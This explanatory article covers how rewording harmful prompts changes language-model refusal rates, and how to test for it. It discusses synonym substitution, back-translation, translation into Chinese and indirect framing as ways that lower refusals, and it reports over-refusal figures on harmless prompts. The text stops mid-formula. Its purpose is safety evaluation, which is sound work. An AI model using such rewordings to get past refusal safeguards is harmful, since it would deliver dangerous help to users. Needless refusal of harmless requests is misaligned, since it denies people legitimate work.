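# How rewording a prompt changes whether language models refuse unsafe requests

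## What a refusal is and why its wording can matter

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Developers who turn one into an assistant also train it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into someone else's computer. A refusal is a response that declines or deflects the user's request. Whether a model refuses depends on the phrasing of a request as well as its content, though ideally only the content would matter. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another that means the same.

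Most safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test requests with a scoring rule) contain only one phrasing of each request. A rewording is a new phrasing meant to ask for the same thing. If a model responds differently to a rewording than to the original wording, its benchmark score describes only the original wording, not the request in general.

The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked the company's o3 model for exactly the same technical information. The model answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. The paper attributes this to training that taught the model to judge the intent implied by a prompt rather than the danger of the answer. This one pair of prompts shows that such reversals can occur in a widely used model, but not how common they are.

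### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model rarely refuses requests. It learns to refuse in later training stages, often called instruction tuning, that turn it into an assistant. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared several open models before and after these stages. For one of them, Apertus, the success rate of harmful requests in a multilingual test fell from 12.2% to 0.7%. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful also rose, from 2.1% to 82.6%. This side effect varies widely between models. For Llama 3.1, the same rate rose only from 2.1% to 4.6%.

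The first of the later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the model so that the wanted response becomes more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes as

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next piece of the wanted response, y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before it, and π_θ is the probability that the model assigns with its current settings θ. E is the average over a mixture of ordinary prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. Nothing in the formula refers to harm. The loss goes down whenever refusal text becomes more likely after the harmful prompts, however the model produces that change. According to the paper, which cites work from 2023, a share of about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for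 the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

A second stage, preference training, uses responses that the model itself produces. Each example pairs two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Neuwinger and colleagues built 58,272 such pairs for Apertus, but only 5,088 concerned harmful prompts. This was because, after supervised training on about 208,000 refusal examples, the model rarely produced the unsafe answer needed as the worse response.

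Reinforcement learning scores each response and trains the model to favor high-scoring ones. OpenAI's older approach based the score for a safety-related prompt on whether the model had correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues replaced this with r = h × s, where h rates helpfulness and s rates safety, each from 0 to 1. A severely unsafe answer therefore scores 0 even if it is helpful, and a safe but useless answer scores low.

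### Meaning or typical words

Because any training set is finite, more than one rule will fit it. Suppose every harmful prompt in a set opened with "Write a guide to" and every harmless prompt was a question. A model that had learned to refuse harmful requests and a model that had learned to refuse requests for guides would score equally well on that set. They would respond differently only to new prompts, such as a request for a guide to pruning roses, which the second model would refuse.

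Real training sets are less extreme, but they contain regularities of this kind. Neuwinger and colleagues added 25,103 short harmless requests to their data because the safety examples would otherwise have paired short task requests almost only with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the term "refusal trigger" for the harmless wording that remains when the explicitly harmful words are deleted from a harmful training prompt. This wording appears in training mostly alongside refusals. In the paper's analysis of internal activations, the harmless prompts that models rejected were closer to these triggers than the harmless prompts they accepted.

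Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, write the distinction as φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x). A prompt x carries one signal from its meaning and another from its surface words, and training may attach refusal to either. They offer the formula as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a claim that the two signals sit in separate parts of the network. In their experiment, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples whose responses opened with a stock refusal and then explained it. The resulting model complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, but it also complied with only 39% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, of the type "How do I blow up a balloon?"

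A model that relied only on surface words would refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words and answer harmful requests that lack them. Kim and Kim's result is direct evidence of the first error. Their training set was small, and commercial developers use far more data, which should rule out the crudest shortcuts. More data leaves fewer rules that fit, but still more than one, so whether a given model responds to meaning still has to be tested.

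### Refusal, unsafe compliance and neither

Many responses to harmful requests are neither refusals nor unsafe compliance, meaning responses that give usable harmful content. A model can misread the request, produce garbled text, or answer too vaguely for anyone to act on. Some responses that fall into neither category are intended. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to choose between a direct answer, a refusal with a suggested alternative, and a "safe-completion", which offers high-level guidance and leaves out the operational detail.

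The distinction matters when comparing two wordings. The following table uses invented data to show ten harmful requests, each given to a model in its original wording and in one rewording.

| Request | Original wording | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 2 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 3 | Refusal | Neither (misread the request) |
| 4 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 5 | Refusal | Neither (too vague to use) |
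| 6 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 7 | Refusal | Neither (incoherent) |
| 8 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 9 | Unsafe compliance | Unsafe compliance |
| 10 | Neither (too vague to use) | Neither (too vague to use) |
| **Total** | **8 refusals, 1 unsafe, 1 neither** | **5 refusals, 1 unsafe, 4 neither** |

Refusal falls from 80% to 50%, while unsafe compliance stays at 10%. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report that the attack success rate rose from 20% to 50%, even though the model complied unsafely no more often than before.

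Refusals and unsafe compliance can fall together. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) labeled the two separately for 370 harmful requests. When they translated the requests from English into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, and its unsafe compliance rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. At least a third of the responses to the translated requests were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe compliance, compared with about a seventh before. Some of these may be incomplete answers, since the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

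The opposite mistake is to assume that a model giving fewer harmful answers has become more cautious. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, altered the text of 300 harmful requests and labeled "comprehension failure" separately. Under the most drastic alteration, harmful compliance across five small models fell from 22.87% to 0.13%, while comprehension failure rose from 0.27% to 65.60%, so the models mostly could not read the request. The exact size of that rise is uncertain because the automated judge labeled answers as comprehension failures more readily than a human annotator did. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports something similar for 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labeled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the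 model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

Studies also define refusal differently, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing figures. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, count any response without substantive help as a refusal, even one that opens with "Sure, here is my response". Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count any response containing a sentence in which the assistant declines, even if the requested content follows. A response that declines and then answers in full is therefore a refusal in the second study but compliance in the first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify responses only by whether the model provided all, part or none of what the user wanted, whatever the model said it would do. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, they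 found full compliance in 17% of responses and partial compliance in 4%.

Harm also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no score doesn't capture. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft had annotators rate prompts and responses separately on a four-point severity scale. When the prompt was harmful, the response was less severe than the prompt in 89.3% of cases, but a less severe response can still be unsafe.

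### The benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks appear again and again in this research. Four of them consist of harmful requests:

- **AdvBench** is an older set whose prompts, as Xie and colleagues point out, are all commands.
- **HarmBench** is a standard framework for comparing automated attacks and refusals, according to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026). It includes 200 "standard" requests that make sense without added context.
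- **StrongREJECT** has 313 prompts and an evaluator that, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, rates how harmful the model's answer actually is.
- **SORRY-Bench** has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and Xie and colleagues supply 20 linguistic variations of every one.

The other two test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests:

- **XSTest** pairs 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe with 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates.
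- **OR-Bench** contains more than 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts in ten categories, as *GSPR* (2025) notes. Researchers often use its hard subset of 1,319, and a separate set of 655 toxic prompts serves as a check.

XSTest contains both harmless and unsafe prompts, and a model's results on the two sets need to be read together. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned to refuse in a psychologically informed way, that rarely refused the harmless prompts but also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, down from 59.0% before the fine-tuning.

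None of these sets is a neutral sample of what people ask. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest are highly repetitive in structure. They consider many OR-Bench prompts ambiguous because a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse them. XSTest's prompts are clearer, but there are few of them.

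### Model size and model family

Researchers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns during training. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters. A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under a common name, usually in several sizes and with similar design and training. Qwen3.5, for example, includes models of 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B.

Comparisons within a family are more informative about the effect of size, because models from different developers differ in many other ways. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, but in Maddula's tests Mistral complied harmfully with 50.14% of the same 2,100 prompts and Llama with 0.48%. Larger models are also not reliably safer across families. On the 200 English HarmBench requests, Neuwinger and colleagues found unsafe compliance rates of 0.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 13.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.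 The two instruction-tuned Apertus models from 2025, at 8B and 70B, both had a rate of 8.5%.

### What a tester has to establish

If a model refuses a request but not a reworded version of it, a tester has three questions to settle before treating this as a safety failure.

A model is right to refuse less often when a rewording turns a harmful request into an abstract question, because the meaning has changed. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a second language model used as a judge labeled 91.9% of the paraphrases as keeping the original intent, but only 82.4% of the versions recast as indirect questions.

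A change in a model's behavior after a prompt is reworded may be due to chance. Assistants usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Small test sets add more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 harmful requests succeed, the true rate could plausibly lie between 41.7% and 58.3%.

Zhang and colleagues replaced a single word in harmful prompts with a milder synonym and tested eight models. The share of refusals fell by 0.08 to 0.23, while the measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04. Measuring only refusals would have suggested a much larger loss of safety.

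## Producing rewordings that ask for the same thing

To test whether wording alone changes a model's response, a tester needs a rewording that asks for the same thing as the original. This property is called intent preservation. Most studies replace single words with synonyms, translate the request into another language and back, or have a language model rewrite it. Each method changes a different aspect of the sentence, and each sometimes changes the request itself.

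### Origins in software testing

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of a report from 1998, proposed building a new test case from an old one and checking how the two outputs relate. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7.31 can still check that a squaring program gives the same result for 7.31 and −7.31.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

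Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

A refusal test can check whether a language model f responds consistently to two wordings of the same request. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy the relation Rᵢ, meaning that they ask for the same thing, then the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ, meaning that the model refuses both or neither. If the model refuses only one, the test shows that it is inconsistent but not which response was wrong, and a model that answers both wordings of a harmful request still passes.

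The relation between the inputs is exact in arithmetic but rarely in language. Cho and colleagues found no paper before 2018 that applied the method to language. From 44 later papers they collected 191 rules, many of which use synonyms, back-translation or paraphrase. They also inspected 967 apparent failures of three language models on ordinary tasks such as answering questions. Only 62% were real failures, and faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, a rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul".

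Researchers who tested text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative, developed similar ideas. A method from 2018, which the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes, searches for a paraphrase that changes the classifier's label. It scores each candidate x̃ against the original x as

S(x, x̃) = min(1, q(x̃ | x) / q(x | x))

where q is the probability that a paraphrasing model assigns. The method accepts only candidates that score at least 0.8, so the model must consider the paraphrase almost as likely as a plain repetition of the sentence. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, then turned such checks into a general testing toolkit called CheckList. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the toolkit includes an "invariance test", in which a change to the input should leave the output the same, and a "directional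 expectation test", in which the output should change in a particular way.

### Synonym substitution

The examples below are invented rewordings of one harmless question, "How do I kill the weeds on my garden path?"

In synonym substitution, a tester picks a word, lists possible replacements, inserts one and adjusts the grammar if necessary. Replacing "kill" with "destroy" gives "How do I destroy the weeds on my garden path?" This changes the vocabulary but not the syntax, and it barely changes the register (how formal or casual the sentence is).

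The most common fault is a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. "Kill" can mean to block a law, so a program that ignores context might replace it with "veto". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" would fit, but the dictionary database WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to a different sense. They checked 26,600 words that one WordNet-based method had replaced in attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to another sense. Software assigned the senses, so these figures are approximate, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

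Other methods don't use a dictionary. One hides the word and has a language model fill the gap, which finds words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same thing. "Grow" fits the gap in the question about weeds as well as "kill" does. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense among this method's top 30 candidates. For another method, which looks for words that occur in similar contexts, the average was 0.22.

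Automatic filters still let through rewordings that changed the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether rewordings from two well-known methods preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that the researchers had set for a valid rewording. One method had changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened the filters to match human judgment, the method's success rate against classifiers fell from over 80% to under 20%.

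A language model can use the whole sentence as context when it proposes a synonym, which should prevent most substitutions that fit the wrong meaning of a word. Zhang and colleagues used one to draft up to ten replacements for the word in each harmful prompt that contributed most to refusal. Each replacement had to keep the meaning and have no association with harm. They could reword only 64% of the prompts this way. For about a quarter, no harm-free synonym existed because the harm was part of the word's meaning, as with "bomb". The other 11% failed structural checks, such as a ban on repeating a neighboring word, even after three redrafts. Results from this method therefore describe only requests whose most sensitive word has a milder equivalent.

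### Back-translation

Back-translation began as a way to check translation programs, according to *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018). The tester translates the request into another language, called the pivot, and then translates the result back. This produces paraphrases because a sentence has no single correct translation. The question about weeds might return as "How can I get rid of weeds on the garden path?" Both words and syntax can change, and unusual or slangy phrasing tends to come back as standard English.

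The errors depend on the pivot language. Translating through a language that usually leaves out possessives may drop the word "my". If the pivot's word for weeds also covers grass, a question about killing weeds may come back as one about killing grass. With a closely related pivot, the sentence may come back unchanged. A distant one, such as Japanese for English, forces more restructuring, which produces more variety but also more chances for error. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) instead gained variety by using two translation systems and two pivots, Czech and Spanish, and keeping several of the top-ranked results from the final step.

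In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), crowd workers rated sentences that had been translated into Czech and back. They judged 65.0% to be grammatical paraphrases, 17.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 17.7% not paraphrases. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, so current systems would probably do better.

Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate and tried up to seven pivots for each request, in a fixed order: Japanese, Finnish, Arabic, Korean, Turkish, Hungarian and Vietnamese. They accepted the first result whose similarity to the original lay between 0.30 and 0.88. The score comes from a standard software tool that compares the two texts character by character:

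similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in matching stretches, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1. The upper limit excludes results that are almost unchanged, and the lower limit excludes those that have probably changed too much.

This score only measures how different a rewording looks, so a separate check of meaning is necessary. Dropping "the" from the question about weeds gives a similarity of 0.95, which is too high to count as a rewording. "How can I get rid of weeds on the garden path?" scores 0.73 and would pass, but so would "How can I grow weeds on the garden path?", which has the same score.

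### Paraphrase by a language model

The third method is to instruct a language model to paraphrase the prompt. The model might produce "What is the most effective way to eliminate weeds growing along a garden path?" This changes the words, syntax and register all at once. The new version is more formal than the original, and it asks for the best method rather than any method.

Language models also tend to soften what they rewrite, and a softened request such as "What are some gentle ways to manage weeds along a path?" calls for different advice. *CLEAR* (2025), which examines how models rewrite arguments, warns that their preference for a positive tone could even turn an argument against something into one in favor of it. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured a related effect in everyday messages. For each tenth of a message that a writing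 assistant rewrote, readers lost 9.7% of the signal of how toxic the message is, but under 1% of the signal of its topic. A check of the topic alone would miss this change.

An ordinary paraphrase may soften a text less than polishing does, because polishing is meant to make the text more courteous. The amount of softening also depends on the instruction. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) told the model to keep the meaning, tone and level of politeness or rudeness exactly the same.

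A model may refuse to reword harmful text. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, asked GPT-4o mini to rephrase 11,905 hateful posts without the hate. It at first produced no rewrite for 4,103 of them, even though the task was to make the posts harmless. With a different instruction, it rewrote 474 of these, which left 30% of all the posts without a rewrite. The researchers suggest that some of these posts have no non-toxic version with the same meaning.

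Such refusals are more common for some texts than for others. *CausalDetox* (2026) had Vicuna-13B write toxic paraphrases for research. The model produced a usable text for 99.57% of the sentences in a dataset of implicit hate, but for only 88.4% in a dataset with more explicit and aggressive language. A tester who keeps only the successful rewrites will have too few of the bluntest requests.

Human editors can repair some flawed rewordings. For *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), annotators reviewed a model's milder versions of toxic Chinese sentences. They accepted 482 without changes, edited 1,085, and discarded 2,856 cases as too toxic.

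### Why Zhou and colleagues wrote the rewordings in advance

These problems led Zhou and colleagues to avoid language models wherever they could. Aligned models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests, "refuse or distort" the inputs that a safety test needs. Some earlier studies had also asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the request before responding. If that model doesn't give a harmful answer, the tester can't tell whether it detected the harm or rewrote the request badly.

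Translation software is not trained to refuse requests, so it processes harmful text like any other. Zhou and colleagues therefore used it for every form of rewording except one. Recasting a request as an indirect or hypothetical question ("indirect framing") requires more restructuring than translation software can do, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for that form. They produced every rewording once, before testing, and sent the same text to all five models.

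Research on toxic-text classifiers suggests that little was lost by using back-translation, the older method. *ToxiGAN* (2026) compared ways of generating extra training examples for these classifiers and found that several methods based on language models did not consistently outperform back-translation, partly because the models tended to avoid writing toxic text.

Zhou and colleagues also tested requests in Chinese and requests that mixed English with Chinese. A model may respond differently to these because its safety training covered little Chinese, or because it understands Chinese less well, and neither reason has much to do with the choice of words. Any figure that pools these requests with English rewordings therefore mixes sensitivity to phrasing with differences between languages. Back-translation doesn't cause this problem, because the request is translated back into English before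 the model under test receives it.

### How often the request survives

Three recent measurements used different judges and different standards, so the following rates are only roughly comparable across studies.

| Rewording | Judge | Judged to keep the request |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation (Zhou and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.9% |
| Translation into Chinese (same study) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% |
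| Mixed English and Chinese (same study) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% |
| Indirect framing (same study) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% |
| Harmful prompt, key word replaced (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Luna / Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58% / 71% |
| Neutral word replaced (same study) | GPT-6 Luna / Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81–86% / 95–97% |
| Mixed methods, sample of 150 (*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*) | Three researchers | 89.3% |
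| Mixed methods, 312 apparent failures (same study) | Three researchers | 28.2% |

Indirect framing was the only form in the study written by a language model, so its low rate may be due to either the form or the model. Zhou and colleagues call this rate approximate. The judge that rated intent preservation also rated the models' responses, so an error in how it interprets a request could affect both ratings.

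The last two rows come from the same set of rewordings. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* describes seven kinds of edit, including substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, and replacing one social group with another. Software checked that every rewording was grammatical, naturally phrased and sufficiently different from the original. Except where the edit replaced a social group, it also checked that the meaning stayed close to the original by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. In a sample of 150 rewordings, 89.3% kept the harmful intent. But in the 312 cases where a model had refused the original wording and appeared to comply with the rewording, only 28.2% of the rewordings kept the intent, and 51.0% clearly did not. The rest were unclear, or the annotators disagreed about them.

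Such a gap can arise because models answer harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rewordings keep a harmful request and 100 make it harmless. If the model answers 2% of the first group and 50% of the second, it answers 18 faithful rewordings and 50 faulty ones. Faithful rewordings then make up 90% of the full set but only 26% of the apparent failures. The better a model is at refusing harmful requests, the larger the share of faulty rewordings among its apparent failures. Each flip therefore still needs checking, even when the average rate of intent preservation is high.

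Earlier work on classifiers found a milder version of this pattern. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged whether reviews expressed the same sentiment after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the original examples, but in only 71% of those the researchers had constructed to be vulnerable to the swap.

Choosing the synonym most likely to work may have a similar effect. In one experiment on harmless prompts by Zhang and colleagues, the two judges accepted 61% and 79% of the substitutions. In another, the researchers chose from several candidates the synonym that their measure associated least with refusal, and the judges accepted only 33% and 53%. The researchers also used different methods to select the word to replace in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

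### Whether a milder word means the same

Some pairs of words differ only in tone. A request for things to do with "kids" calls for the same answer as one for things to do with "children." In other pairs, the stronger word adds information. Replacing "sneak" with "take" in "How do I sneak a cookie from the jar?" removes the request for a way to avoid being noticed. A useful test is whether a complete answer to one wording would also be a complete answer to the other.

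Morris and colleagues recommend asking people directly whether a rewording preserves the meaning. They advise against asking how similar two sentences are, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning. For example, replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" changes the meaning completely.

Even a rewording that passes this test can change what the right response is. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that labels text as modern or early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but should change the label. The same may apply to refusal if a harsh word is evidence of what the user intends to do. People who think a model should consider a user's apparent purpose can accept a fuller answer to the milder wording, while those who think only the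 danger of the answer matters, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training, would expect both wordings to get the same treatment.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separate task from intent by writing harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. A well-calibrated model should adjust its help as the intent changes, which makes this a directional test in CheckList's terms. A synonym that removes the only sign of malice may move a request from the malicious version to the ambiguous one. If the model's decision to refuse then flips, that is weaker evidence of a safety failure, because the rewording changed the stated intent as well as the words.

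The two judges that Zhang and colleagues used seem to have applied different standards for whether two prompts ask for the same thing. They agreed on 80% of 4,803 pairs of prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 882 pairs that GPT-6 Luna rejected, and rejected only 81 that GPT-6 Luna accepted. Each judge repeated its verdict at least 94% of the time when asked again about a sample of the pairs, so most of the disagreement comes from one judge being stricter than the other, not from chance. Human annotators did not check the pairs, so it is unclear which standard is closer to how people read such requests.

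## Measuring the change and ruling out noise

A tester should send the same original prompts and rewordings to every model under test, using the same settings. Zhou and colleagues also gave their five models the same system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each response, and the tester compares the labels for the original and reworded versions of each request. Before attributing a changed label to the wording, the tester needs to know how often labels change when the wording stays the same and how often the judge is wrong.

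### Repeating the original wording

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical responses, but in practice they often don't. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes this to the way servers process prompts in batches. The makeup of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can cause tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, these differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges. In the paper's tests at temperature 0, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the labels changed.

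Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% did at temperature 1.0. Two runs would disagree less often, because five runs give a label more chances to change. Still, a tester who ran each wording once at temperature 1.0 would see many label changes that the wording did not cause.

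Zhou and colleagues found far less noise. They sent the original wordings five times at temperature 0 to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in their text, none of the 370 requests became newly unsafe for either model. (With 370 requests, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.0%.)

Several differences between the two studies probably explain the gap:

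- Zhou and colleagues counted only changes between safe and unsafe, while Larsen's three labels also register a move from refusal to a partial answer. When Larsen merged those two labels, the share of prompts with changing labels across all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.
- Larsen's prompts included 112 requests about copyrighted text, and 89.3% of these had unstable labels. The set used by Zhou and colleagues had no copyright category.
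- Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it added noise of its own.

The zero therefore holds for two models, one set of requests and one temperature, and other testers need to measure their own noise.

Psychologists make the same distinction when they check a questionnaire. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) borrow their terms in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, using test-retest reliability for agreement between repeated runs of one prompt and parallel-forms reliability for agreement between different versions of it. Parallel-forms reliability is hard to interpret without test-retest reliability. For example, in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real. Changing the sample images in the prompt altered 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers and 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's,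 but GPT-5.4's answers also changed more when the same prompt was rerun. The change from new sample images was at most 1.3 times the change from rerunning for GPT-5.4, and at least 3.4 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Testers need more runs to estimate how often a model fails than to find its most common response to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the most common label of five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, and for 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent identical prompts up to 100 times and found that the estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

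### Four measures of change

Suppose a tester has n requests, each in its original wording (numbered 0) and in k rewordings (numbered 1 to k). Let uᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to wording j of request i is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if that response is a refusal, and 0 otherwise.

The flip rate is the share of requests whose label differs between the original wording and one particular rewording j:

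Fⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢⱼ − uᵢ₀)²

The square makes changes in both directions count as 1. A tester can compute the same rate for refusals by replacing u with r.

The newly unsafe share covers all the rewordings together. It counts requests that the model handled safely in the original wording but answered unsafely in at least one rewording:

N = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ₀) × max(uᵢ₁, …, uᵢₖ)

The union rate also includes the requests that were unsafe from the start:

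U = (1/n) Σᵢ max(uᵢ₀, uᵢ₁, …, uᵢₖ)

It always equals the unsafe rate for the original wording plus the newly unsafe share.

The mixed share is the share of requests that the model refuses in some wordings but not in others:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max(rᵢ₀, …, rᵢₖ) − min(rᵢ₀, …, rᵢₖ) ]

The following invented results show how far the four measures can differ.

| Request | Original wording | Back-translation | Synonym |
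|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| 2 | Refusal | Unsafe | Refusal |
| 3 | Refusal | Refusal | Unsafe |
| 4 | Unsafe | Refusal | Unsafe |
| 5 | Refusal | Neither | Refusal |

The unsafe rate is 20% for both the original wording and the back-translation, so comparing the two rates would show no effect. But request 2 changed from safe to unsafe and request 4 from unsafe to safe, which makes the flip rate 40%. Requests 2 and 3 are newly unsafe (40%), and adding request 4 gives a union rate of 60%, higher than the rate for any single wording. The mixed share is 80% because it also includes request 5, where the model stopped refusing but didn't give a harmful answer.

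Published figures don't always follow these definitions. Larsen, for example, uses "flip rate" for the share of prompts that receive more than one label across repeated runs of the same text.

### Comparing wordings request by request

In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini received 370 requests in English and in Chinese translation. With the translation, 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. The flip rate was (24 + 2)/370, or 7.0%, and the unsafe rate rose by (24 − 2)/370, or 5.9 percentage points.

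McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split this lopsided arising by chance. It uses only the 26 requests whose label changed. If the translation had no effect on the overall rate, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of 2 or fewer heads in 26 tosses is

(1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ = 352 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.000005

The three numbers in the brackets count the ways to get zero, one and two heads. The two-sided p-value is double the result, or about 0.00001, because an equally lopsided split in the other direction would have been just as notable.

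This was one of 20 tests, covering four rewordings on each of five models. If none of the rewordings had any effect, 20 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce one false alarm on average. Zhou and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. The corrected p-value here is at most about 0.0002, so chance remains a very unlikely explanation.

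When few labels change, the exact test is too conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. For eight changes split 7 to 1, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios with a threshold of 5%, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

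A test can also miss a real effect. The median number of changed labels in the 20 tests was 26. With that many changes, the split must be at least 19 to 7 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, even before any correction. Zhou and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect with 26 changes only if the true split was about 78 to 22 or more extreme. A nonsignificant result from such a test is weak evidence that a rewording is harmless.

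Matching results by request makes better use of a small test set than comparing two overall percentages. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions. A test that matched the answers needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than one that treated the two sets of results as unrelated. Applied to two wordings, Kotawala's formula for the number of requests needed is

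N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (F − d²) / d²

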